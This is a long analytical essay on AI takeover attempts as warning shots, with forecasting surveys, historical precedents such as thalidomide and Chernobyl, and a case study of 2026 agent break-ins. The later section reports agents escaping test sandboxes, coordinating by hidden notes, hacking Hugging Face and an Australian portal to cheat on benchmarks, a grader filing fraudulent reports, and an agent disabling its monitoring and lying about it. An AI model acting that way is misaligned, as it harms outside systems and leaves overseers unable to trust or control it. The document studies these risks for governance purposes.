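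Failed attempts therefore come mainly from systems that understand why power is useful but misjudge their chances of getting it, or are desperate enough to try despite poor odds. Carlsmith warns that the period in which such systems exist could be very short. Recognizing the benefits of power may require much the same understanding as recognizing the consequences of getting caught, so an AI might learn to do both at almost the same time.

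If misaligned AI systems turn out to be numerous, varied and short-lived, a failed attempt seems more likely than not to come before a successful one. If copies of one long-lived model do most of the world's work, the mutiny is the better comparison, and Shah's 20% estimate would be too high.

### Whether the failure would be a clear one

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book against building superintelligence, offers little hope that early failures would help. Its online supplement, in the section *Will there be warning shots?*, argues that a superintelligence would not make the clumsy mistake that lets people shut it down. A disaster that humans survive would therefore almost have to come from a much weaker AI, and people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say that the answer was a better AI for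 pandemic defence. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, they might say that the model had been too stupid to notice, and build a cleverer one.

They also doubt that alarm will grow in proportion to danger, since an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. They wrote in August 2025 that the world had reacted with a collective shrug when models tried to escape in laboratory tests, which happened rarely and in contrived settings. A slightly more competent escape attempt would therefore be treated as old news.

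The argument is persuasive about superintelligence, but it leaves out the many systems between a chatbot that helps a terrorist and an AI that cannot lose. These systems might win a takeover attempt, and the threshold rule gives some of them a reason to try. In the takeover example, several thousand copies attacked early, without a terrorist directing them, because an engineer had noticed their network traffic. The argument does show that many contained AI disasters would neither be takeover attempts nor resemble them, so people may experience these milder disasters first and learn little from them about takeover attempts.

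An attempt by one AI may also not stay a single attempt. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith distinguishes four ways in which AI systems could be strong enough to disempower humanity:

- one system could do it alone;
- several could do it by coordinating;
- several could do it without coordinating, if they all sought power within a short period;
- several could do it without coordinating even if their attempts were spread over a long period.

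He thinks people have a fair chance of preventing any one system from becoming strong enough to win alone, by keeping power widely spread and defences strong. Preventing the others is harder, because the usual defence against a powerful AI is more powerful AI.

A first takeover attempt can trigger others. It might damage defences, raising other systems' chances of success above the thresholds at which they would act. Its discovery might lead to tighter security, which would give every other misaligned system less reason to wait. Some systems might join the first if it appears to be winning. A failed attempt is therefore useful as a warning only if it comes well before the next serious attempt. If people stopped one AI on Monday and four others acted on Tuesday, the failure would have come first, but people would have had too little time to respond to it.

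People could learn a lot in that time. Carlsmith points out that even if people must avoid an existential failure on the first try, they can still learn beforehand by studying failures short of catastrophe, including cases where they catch an AI attempting a takeover. People have sometimes got a hard thing right at the first attempt by practising on easier ones, as with the Moon landing. But an AI may behave differently when it knows that the stakes are low. In the 2025 post, Carlsmith was gloomier, writing that work on controlling superintelligent AI does not allow trial and error on the failures that matter most for safety. The two statements are compatible, because a failed attempt by a weaker AI shows how that AI fails, but someone still has to judge how far the lesson applies to a stronger one.

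The book's argument suggests that AI companies are poorly placed to learn even that much. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer typically retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what inside the model caused it.

### What forecasters expect

No major survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to ask for the probability of a failed takeover attempt. The closest evidence comes from questions about AI disasters of different sizes.

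The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, asked a panel several such questions in May and June 2026. In its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate prediction, said 70%, and members of the public said 35%. If such an event does happen, both the experts and the superforecasters gave even odds that it would come by 2035. They most often expected it to involve errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks, followed by military systems, which is closer to the grid failure than to the takeover attempt.

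The same panel considered an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The experts' median answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves up to 2030:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI remains a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

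Even with rapid progress, the experts thought a very large catastrophe by 2050 was far less likely than an event that kills fifty people. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before any disaster reached the 10% threshold. Shah has roughly the same view of warnings.

The panel's questions do not separate extinction from catastrophes that people survive, because extinction would also kill more than 10% of humanity. A takeover that killed few people would not count under the 10% question.

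A larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), has the same limitation to a greater degree. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. They estimated that if companies and governments carried on as before, 18 of the 24 risks would each have more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities, a category that covers human misuse and accidents as well as misaligned AI. With practical and affordable precautions, five risks stayed above 10%.

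In those results, "catastrophic" is the top level of a scale that MIT FutureTech published with the study. That level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion of damage, and it also includes threats to humanity's existence, global economic collapse and authoritarian lock-in. A $100 billion software failure and human extinction would get the same rating, so the percentages don't show whether the experts were thinking mostly of contained disasters or permanent ones.

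The two surveys are hard to reconcile. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also gave a one-in-four chance of a major event by 2031, apparently again assuming that one happens by 2050, which would make the experts' overall chance about 16%. That is lower than the 21.5% that Saeri and colleagues found for a single kind of risk, even though the panel's event needed only 50 deaths. The gap may come partly from comparing medians with averages, which a few very worried experts can pull up, and partly from harms that only the Delphi study counted, such as damage to privacy and democracy. Saeri and colleagues treat their percentages as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies.

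The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 gives a cleaner separation because it asked about catastrophe and extinction separately. Its subject experts' median forecasts were a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and roughly a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. Subtracting one median from the other is crude, but it suggests that they expected about three in four such catastrophes to leave survivors. Those survivors might not still be in charge, so this is at most an upper limit on the share of these catastrophes that would be contained.

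The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 2%, a sixth of the experts' figure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so their track records do not settle who is right.

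## Forecasting the effect on governance: criteria and the historical record

If people survive an AI disaster and keep control, much depends on what their governments do next. A government might limit the kind of AI that caused the harm, or only require companies to report such events sooner. Or it might spend all its effort on repairs and leave its AI policy unchanged.

### Eight criteria for a warning that works

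A 2026 analysis on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, calls a warning shot successful only if it leads to effective action against the danger from superintelligence. Its authors favour halting progress towards such systems. They list eight conditions:

- Likely: the event has a real chance of happening.
- Timely: it happens while prevention is still possible.
- Visceral: it makes a strong impression.
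- Sudden: the harm arrives quickly enough that people don't get used to it by degrees.
- Unexpected: it falls well outside what people thought plausible, so they have a reason to change their minds.
- Attributed to AI: people believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did.
- Producing backlash: people turn against further AI development instead of asking for more of it.
- With a response available: someone has already worked out a legitimate policy, and well-placed people support it.

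The authors judged several kinds of event by the first seven conditions. They set the eighth aside because it depends little on the event itself. Their reasoning about two of the events comes to roughly this:

| Condition | Pandemic caused with AI's help | AI-assisted attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Plausible, since AI already lets more people attempt dangerous work on pathogens | Plausible, though defenders also have AI and attackers may lack a motive |
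| Timely | Doubtful, since a severe pandemic could absorb governments while AI development continued | Plausible, since AI agents already carry out cyberattacks |
| Visceral | Strong | Strong if everyday services stop |
| Sudden | Strong | Doubtful, since attacks may get worse gradually |
| Unexpected | Strong | Weak, unless the damage or the AI's role is extreme |
| Attributed to AI | Weak | Fairly strong |
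| Producing backlash | Weak | Weak, since people would probably want AI defences |

Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a virus designed with AI might carry no trace of its origin. An AI company could search its records for conversations that helped the attacker, but it may have deleted them or prefer to hide them. A careful attacker would also spread the work over several accounts and models. Even if investigators established the cause, people would want AI's help in developing vaccines.

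Exercises at RAND, an American research organisation, had similar results. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, 119 officials, analysts and other experts worked through a scenario in which an AI-generated virus was accidentally released. They most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning. This is weak evidence about backlash, because asking people which capabilities they need tends to produce a list of capabilities, but it shows how easily people can come to treat a disaster involving AI as a problem of pandemic preparedness.

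The LessWrong post compares two attacks on infrastructure that predate capable AI agents. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and the attack got little attention outside the security profession. In 2021 criminals broke into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped pumping, and drivers queued for petrol. This attack did less technical damage than the Ukrainian one but got far more attention.

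The paper concludes that quite possibly no warning shot will produce an adequate response, so nobody should wait for one. When the list of conditions is long, a disaster can be likely to meet each one and still be unlikely to meet them all. If a disaster had an 80% chance of meeting each of the eight conditions, independently of the others, it would meet all eight only 17% of the time. Five such disasters would give a 60% chance that at least one met them all, but only if their failures were unrelated. They would be related if, for example, nobody had drafted a usable policy, because governments would then be as unprepared for the fifth disaster as for the first.

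The analysis leaves escaped AI systems for later work, although the takeover example would meet its conditions better than a pandemic would. A nineteen-day hunt for rogue copies would be sudden and hard to forget, and the AI's part in it would be hard to deny. The grid failure would meet the conditions less well, because people could reasonably blame one product and ask for a better one. The backlash condition also assumes that the remedy proposed in the analysis is the right one. Someone who thinks that better security and monitoring would be enough doesn't need the public to turn against AI development.

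### Focusing events and policy windows

John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), described three largely separate streams in policymaking: problems that people notice, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. A policy window opens when someone can join all three. It usually closes quickly, as attention moves on or sympathetic officials leave.

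Thomas Birkland applied this to disasters in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, concentrates that harm on a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. He found that such events have more effect on policy when an organised community of specialists is ready to use them. Seismologists and engineers formed such a community for earthquakes and pressed for better preparation, but hurricanes had no equivalent. Congress had argued over oil spill bills since the 1970s, and it passed one within about 17 months of the Exxon Valdez running aground in Alaska in 1989.

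This makes the eighth condition more important than its place at the end of the list suggests. A disaster makes people want action, but the proposals already in circulation largely determine what gets done. *preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the hopeful view that pauses in AI development and mandatory oversight may become open to discussion only after an incident, because governments find it easier to respond to a demonstrated failure than a predicted one. *the myth of ai warning shots as cavalry* replies that a disaster warns only those who already have some idea of what it would mean, so advocates have to persuade people beforehand. A third post, *warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, doubts that even this would be enough when political groups get their news from separate feeds and may not agree on what happened.

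### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. It caused severe malformations in roughly 10,000 children before the company withdrew it in November 1961. The United States mostly avoided the harm because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), repeatedly refused to accept the evidence offered for the drug's safety.

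Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over its prices, and opponents had badly weakened his bill by the time the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story in July 1962. Congress then passed a stronger version without a dissenting vote, though it left out his measures against high prices, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October. Until then, a company could start selling a new drug if the FDA failed to object in time. The new law required FDA approval before sale and controlled studies showing that the drug worked. It also made researchers obtain consent from the people they tested drugs on.

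The proposal was therefore ready, though its author had written it largely for another purpose. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so requiring proof of effectiveness would not have kept it off the market. But the approval requirement did address the underlying danger, because a regulator no longer had to act before a deadline to stop an unsafe drug. The American public also acted on what was largely a near miss for them.

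### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, and researchers have found no clear effect on health. Besides faulty equipment, a presidential commission blamed poor training, confusing control rooms and complacency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules on the last three, and by December the industry had set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Congress did not adopt the presidential commission's proposal to replace the regulator's five commissioners with a single head.

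These changes dealt with much of what had gone wrong at the plant, though the detailed proposals mostly came afterwards. The owners had a strong reason to cooperate, because another accident at any company's reactor could have ruined them all. American reactor orders had already been falling, so the accident's effect on the pace of construction is harder to judge.

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted two treaties through the International Atomic Energy Agency. One obliges a country to notify others of an accident whose radiation may cross its borders, and the other provides for international help after an accident. Negotiators could start from voluntary guidelines that the agency had published on both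 subjects in the previous two years.

Neither treaty restricts how anyone builds or runs a reactor. Soviet engineers addressed the physical cause of the accident by modifying other reactors of the Chernobyl type, but the last reactor at Chernobyl kept running until December 2000. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, commits governments to general safety principles and to reviewing one another's reports, but it sets no penalty for poor performance.

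### Hiroshima and the Baruch Plan

Some scientists had thought about controlling nuclear weapons before anyone used one. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to approach the Soviet Union about controlling them. Seven months after the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, a group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal completed a detailed American proposal. An international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of nuclear production. Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, adding punishments that no country could veto.

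The plan would have addressed the root danger. But it let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own programme. The Soviet delegates wanted a ban on the weapons first. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then failed in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

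Governance changed only at the national level. Congress put the American atomic programme under civilian control and tightened its secrecy, even towards Britain. Seeing the bomb's destructive power also led the Soviet Union, the main rival, to build its own faster. Stalin set up a special committee to speed up the work within two weeks of Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in August 1949.

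### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to send, translate and deliver. On 20 June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct link, the hotline. On 5 August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

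Neither idea was new. The United States had suggested better communications at disarmament talks earlier in 1962, and the three governments had been negotiating over tests since 1958. They had failed to agree on a complete ban partly because, in early 1963, the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year and the Soviets offered three. The treaty avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests, which were hard to detect from abroad.

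The hotline dealt directly with one cause of the danger, and the treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout. But both superpowers kept their nuclear weapons and carried out most of their tests after signing the treaty, and the Soviet arsenal grew from roughly 3,000 warheads to about 40,000 by 1986.

| Event | Measure | Time taken | What the parties had to give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, withdrawn November 1961 | US drug law | 11 months | Companies lost the right to sell without approval |
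| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Industry inspection body | 9 months | Reactor owners lost some independence |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Notification and assistance treaties | 5 months | Governments lost some secrecy |
| Hiroshima, August 1945 | Baruch Plan | Failed after 17 months | The superpowers would have lost their weapons or the right to build them |
| Missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline | 8 months | Almost nothing |
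| Missile crisis, October 1962 | Partial test ban | 9 months | The superpowers lost open-air tests but could test underground |

Having a proposal ready clearly helps with speed, but it was not enough for the Baruch Plan to succeed. Its sponsors had a fairly complete design within a year of Hiroshima, but the Soviet Union, whose agreement they needed most, did not accept it.

### Soares's argument from COVID-19

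In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recalled that in early 2021 he had advised people worried about AI to practise on pandemics first (So8res, 2022). He argued that if people could not get governments to ban gain-of-function research just after a pandemic had killed tens of millions, they would not get governments to coordinate on AI. Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, and critics fear that an altered virus could escape from a laboratory.

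He thought the pandemic case should have been far easier than AI. Governments often pay for the research, and in his view only a handful of scientists really wanted it. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe is more abstract. Yet by October 2022, despite what he called valiant effort, the campaign had achieved "approximately nothing". The American government was still funding dangerous work and neglecting vaccine infrastructure.

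Soares considered two reasons for hope. The first was that AI may require only modest and imprecise help from governments, a view he admitted he did not understand. The second was that influence may depend on seniority, and sensible advisers who were junior in 2021 will be senior by 2041. He had some sympathy for this view but doubted that good advisers have much effect. He concluded that anyone who relies on a warning shot has to explain why sensible people will have so much more influence the second time.

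Kokotajlo replied in a comment on the post that COVID-19 is only one case. A government can fail at something easy and succeed at something harder, so he thought some hope, perhaps 10%, was still reasonable. Others cited as successes the bans on chemical weapons and ozone-depleting gases, and the slow spread of nuclear weapons. Critics elsewhere added the Y2K computer repairs and the American programme to secure Soviet nuclear material. Kaj Sotala recalled a finding by the researcher Anders Sandberg that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. That explains several of the successes, but it also implies that AI will be hard to limit, because a great many people want it.

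A second reply was that Soares had the wrong decision-makers in mind. Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah expected a warning shot to work mainly on AI companies, by convincing their staff that the danger is real and that they should use particular safety methods. Lawrence Chan thought the government officials involved would also be different, since Washington treats AI as a matter of national security. A commenter answered that this might make Washington race harder. Jacob Cannell cited the precedent of the atomic bomb, which governments built after physicists warned that it was possible.

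Fabian Schimpf questioned whether officials had received any warning about laboratories, since many believed the virus had come from animals. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, replied that officials had also neglected vaccines, which protect people wherever a virus comes from. This is a good answer, although it changes the criticism from ignoring one danger to general negligence.

Two commenters, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, disagreed about how likely a warning shot is and how much it would help. Larsen gave one a less than 10% chance of happening. If it did happen, he thought there was an 80% chance that people would shift substantial effort to safety and a 70% chance that this would be enough, which makes the chance of success 56%. Lifland put the chance of a warning shot at 75%, then multiplied it by 50% for having a good plan, 35% for having the influence to carry it out and 5%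 for the plan making the difference between doom and a good future. The result is 0.66% overall, or about 0.9% once a warning has happened. Part of the gap between 56% and 0.9% arises because Lifland counted only worlds that would otherwise be doomed. Most of the rest is a disagreement about how hard it is to make AI safe, which no study of governments can settle.

### What happened to gain-of-function research

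American policy on risky pathogen research has changed considerably since 2022. According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), the pandemic spurred the Biden administration to widen the range of experiments that need special review. Universities prepared for the new rules to take effect on 6 May 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* records that on 5 May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them.

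Trump's order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), called for a halt to federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research, citing COVID-19 as evidence of the risk. It gave officials 120 days to write a permanent policy. That September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadline had passed with no policy. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) appeared more than ten months late.

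The U.S. policy on high-risk life sciences research bars federal money for work that could seriously harm society by changing a biological agent in any of seven ways, such as making it spread more easily or resist treatment. An independent body will review doubtful cases, and scientists who fail to report forbidden work can lose federal funding for up to five years. In the National Institutes of Health's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

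The ban applies only to funding for the research. Stopping all such work in the United States would take further legislation, according to a footnote, and no worldwide ban exists. Scientists may still design new pathogens entirely on computers unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* describes a similar gap in the screening of synthetic DNA orders, which Congress could close by passing legislation that has already been drafted.

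The ban may also be too broad. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who supports stricter control, said officials could apply it too loosely or too strictly. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology said the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research. Officials had suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The projects remain suspended, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. A review of some 7,000 publications, described in Think Global Health, had found that most work of this general type does not involve the most dangerous pathogens.

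Soares's description of the policy response as "approximately nothing" was fair in 2022 but is wrong now. Two politically opposed administrations have since acted on the danger of gain-of-function research, and one of them banned funding for it. Soares also treated a ban as plainly correct, but many microbiologists think a broad ban would lead to more deaths, so some of the delay came from disagreement about the right policy.

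Only the delay still supports his case. Trump's order came more than five years after the pandemic was declared, and the permanent policy took another fourteen months. A limit on computing that came so late would cover far too little, because on Barnett's figures a dangerous model would by then need only a small fraction of the chips.

### Preparing the response in advance

Governments can shorten the delay by deciding beforehand who will do what. This includes drafting laws and making sure someone is able to carry them out. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, propose a way to prepare without predicting which crisis will come. They use British planning for influenza to show the danger of preparing for a single scenario. Influenza headed the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting plans did not account for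 spread by people without symptoms, which happened with COVID-19.

They sort AI crises into four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each class, they vary three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and look for scenarios that fit each of the eight combinations. They then ask which capabilities a government would need in each scenario. A capability is an action applied to a target, such as containing a model that a company has already deployed. Raters judge whether a government could use each capability without special preparation, whether it could be replaced, how well it would work and what harm it would do to others.

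The research team has so far rated 13 of 65 capabilities. Officials would need to prepare all but one of these in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios require 12 of the 13, with no substitutes, so a government that had 11 might still fail. The ratings are the team's own judgements, and no capability has been rated more than twice, so the numbers could easily change. The pattern is still believable, because detecting a rogue system achieves little if the government has no legal power to shut down the computers the system runs on.

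Coordination was useful in most scenarios, and it costs little. Mengesha and colleagues suggest naming a lead institution for each class of crisis and checking in advance which contacts at AI companies and allied governments would help. But if a government counts only the capabilities that would decisively stop a crisis, containing deployed models ranks first and coordination falls almost to the bottom, since a government could coordinate well and still be unable to stop the AI.

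Reporting rules have the same problem. The European Union has required companies to report serious AI incidents since August 2026. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's will follow in January 2027. All three assume that whoever receives a report can find the cause, contain the system and repair the damage.

### How famous cases mislead

Thalidomide is famous partly because a law followed it. Suppose 100 disasters occur and 10 lead to binding limits. If historians write about 8 of those 10 but only 9 of the other 90, a reader will find 17 disasters, almost half of which led to binding limits, even though the true rate is one in ten.

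Forgotten cases are easy to find. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a secret Soviet weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and President Yeltsin did not admit a military cause until 1992. The accident met several of the eight conditions but not attribution, and the weapons programme continued. It was a much clearer warning about laboratory leaks than COVID-19, but it led to almost no change in governance.

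Selection can also make governments look worse than they are. Chan pointed out that people may not remember the sensible things governments have done, because there is little to write about when a rule prevents disasters. The result also depends on when the cases are counted. COVID-19 counted as a failure for gain-of-function policy in 2022 but as a partial success in 2026. Researchers can reduce both problems by choosing a type of disaster first and then following every case for a fixed time, much as Birkland did with earthquakes, hurricanes and oil spills. Nobody can yet do this for contained AI disasters on the scale of the two examples, so any forecast has to use cases from other fields and allow for selection bias.

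### What to expect after a contained AI disaster

New reporting rules are the safest prediction. The Chernobyl treaty and the hotline were agreed within months of the crises that prompted them because silence or delay had just frightened people, diplomats could build on earlier work, and nobody had to give up a weapon or a profitable product. An AI disaster that officials learned about late would create the same demand. In the takeover example, the copies falsified the logs that their overseers read, so legislators would need little persuading to require better reporting.

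Binding limits are most likely when a bill already has sponsors, an agency can enforce it and the affected companies can keep selling most of their products, as was the case with the drug law. Limits between rival countries also require each side to be able to verify the other's compliance without much trust, as with the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests. A government can act alone when it pays for the dangerous activity, as with pathogen research, but private companies pay for most AI development. A limit that would prevent the next takeover attempt looks more like the Baruch Plan, because competing powers would have to give up something that each thinks it may need and let inspectors in.

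The percentages below are rough judgements, not frequencies. "Leading power" means the United States or China, and the period is the two years after the disaster ends.

| Outcome | After the takeover attempt | After the grid failure |
|---|---|---|
| New or wider duties to report AI incidents in at least one leading power | 90% | 85% |
| New binding rules on where or how companies may use AI in at least one | 75% | 70% |
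| Binding limits on training more capable AI in at least one | 45% | 10% |
| Limits on such training that both accept and can verify | 10% | 2% |

The two disasters differ most in the third row. After the grid failure, legislators could deal with the cause by requiring backup controls and separate software for each region. They would then have little reason to restrict training. Rules of that kind would not remove the underlying danger after the takeover attempt. The AI agent break-ins of 2026 are a better test of the first row than of the last, because they did far less harm than either example.

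Preparation could change the estimate in the last row more than any other. If American and Chinese engineers had already tested a way to inspect each other's data centres without exposing secrets, 25% would be more reasonable than 10%. The method would have to exist before the disaster, since the hotline and the test ban both built on earlier talks and still took most of a year.

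## Checking the forecast against the AI agent break-ins of 2026

During 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into real computer systems while their developers were training or testing them. Nobody died, and the damage was tiny compared with either imagined disaster, but companies and governments still had to find out what had happened, decide whom to tell and choose what to change. OpenAI disclosed the largest break-in in July, so by early December companies and governments had had less than five months to respond, whereas the forecast covers two years.

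### What the agents did

In the most serious case, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents began leaving notes for one another on 12 May, and one reached the internet on 26 May. A team at the company saw some of this at the time. The people who handled a related system failure in early July did not realise what it meant, so they made repairs and let the tests resume. By 12 July the agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts over a million AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. A week later they took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

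Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI did and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. An alarm at OpenAI went off three days later, and on 21 July the company said its models were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that on 20 July OpenAI had described another model that left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

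The agents were trying to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Most agents already had an answer, but some had read online that the test also checked how they got it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so breaking into Hugging Face didn't raise their scores.

On 19 June an OpenAI agent doing ordinary research on medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but emailed the agency only on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The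 email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and nobody noticed it until the next afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. In Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), the deputy prime minister described the impact as relatively minor, since the agent had reached only aggregated statistics, but called the delay utterly unacceptable.

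Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed three break-ins on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August, then searched about 481 million records without finding another as serious. All four happened in hacking exercises built by one outside company. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open:

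- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and deleted some records.
- An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts, then stopped once it realised that they were real. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points, it usually carried on.
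- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abandon its task.

In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real. It found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the exercise. In July it had blamed the incidents mainly on operational mistakes, because the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. It changed its view after experiments in which researchers gave Mythos 5 clearer signs that its surroundings were real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence became unambiguous.

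On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to American government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal tests.

None of these break-ins was a takeover attempt. The agents were after test answers, statistics or the secret text that ends a hacking exercise, and nothing in either company's account suggests they sought lasting control over people. The Hugging Face agents came closer to worrying behaviour than the others. Some stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access for what they called the "swarm". One hesitated to run unauthorised code on a real company's servers, then treated another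 agent's "GO" as permission, while others refused to join in.

Anthropic's finding about concealment applies only to its four cybersecurity cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes how, on 6 October, a model that OpenAI used as an automatic grader tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings. According to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026), one agent weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it. Neither case was a bid for power, but both give reason to doubt that agents will leave an honest record.

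### The Hugging Face breach on the eight conditions

The eight conditions for a successful warning shot were written with larger events in mind, but they can be applied to this one.

- Likely: met, since it happened. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute among those that announced serious containment failures within weeks of it.
- Timely: met. Training a leading model still takes thousands of chips, so governments could still limit it. They have less time to contain hacking ability, which OpenAI expects many other models to match soon, including some that anyone can download.
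- Visceral: not met. Nobody lost electricity or medical care, and OpenAI's customers noticed nothing.
- Sudden: partly met. The story broke within five days, but related disclosures then trickled out until October.
- Unexpected: partly met. OpenAI called the breach unprecedented. Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, found that researchers who had long warned of such events felt vindicated, while some critics thought the result unsurprising because OpenAI had turned off safeguards for the test.
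- Attributed to AI: met. Hugging Face identified the attacker as an AI system before it knew whose, and OpenAI confirmed it.
- Producing backlash: mostly not met. A few campaigners renewed their calls for a ban on superintelligence. But Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI, and both companies argued for giving defenders more access to capable AI.
- Response available: partly met. Two members of Congress had a bill ready the next day. It dealt with reporting incidents and shutting systems down, and would not have limited the training of stronger ones.

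The breach therefore met three conditions, partly met three and failed two. For anyone who wants to halt AI progress, it was an unsuccessful warning shot. Security engineers and regulators can act without public alarm or a backlash, so one would expect changes inside AI companies and interest from government specialists, but no costly limits on development. Events so far have roughly matched that expectation.

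### How companies and governments responded

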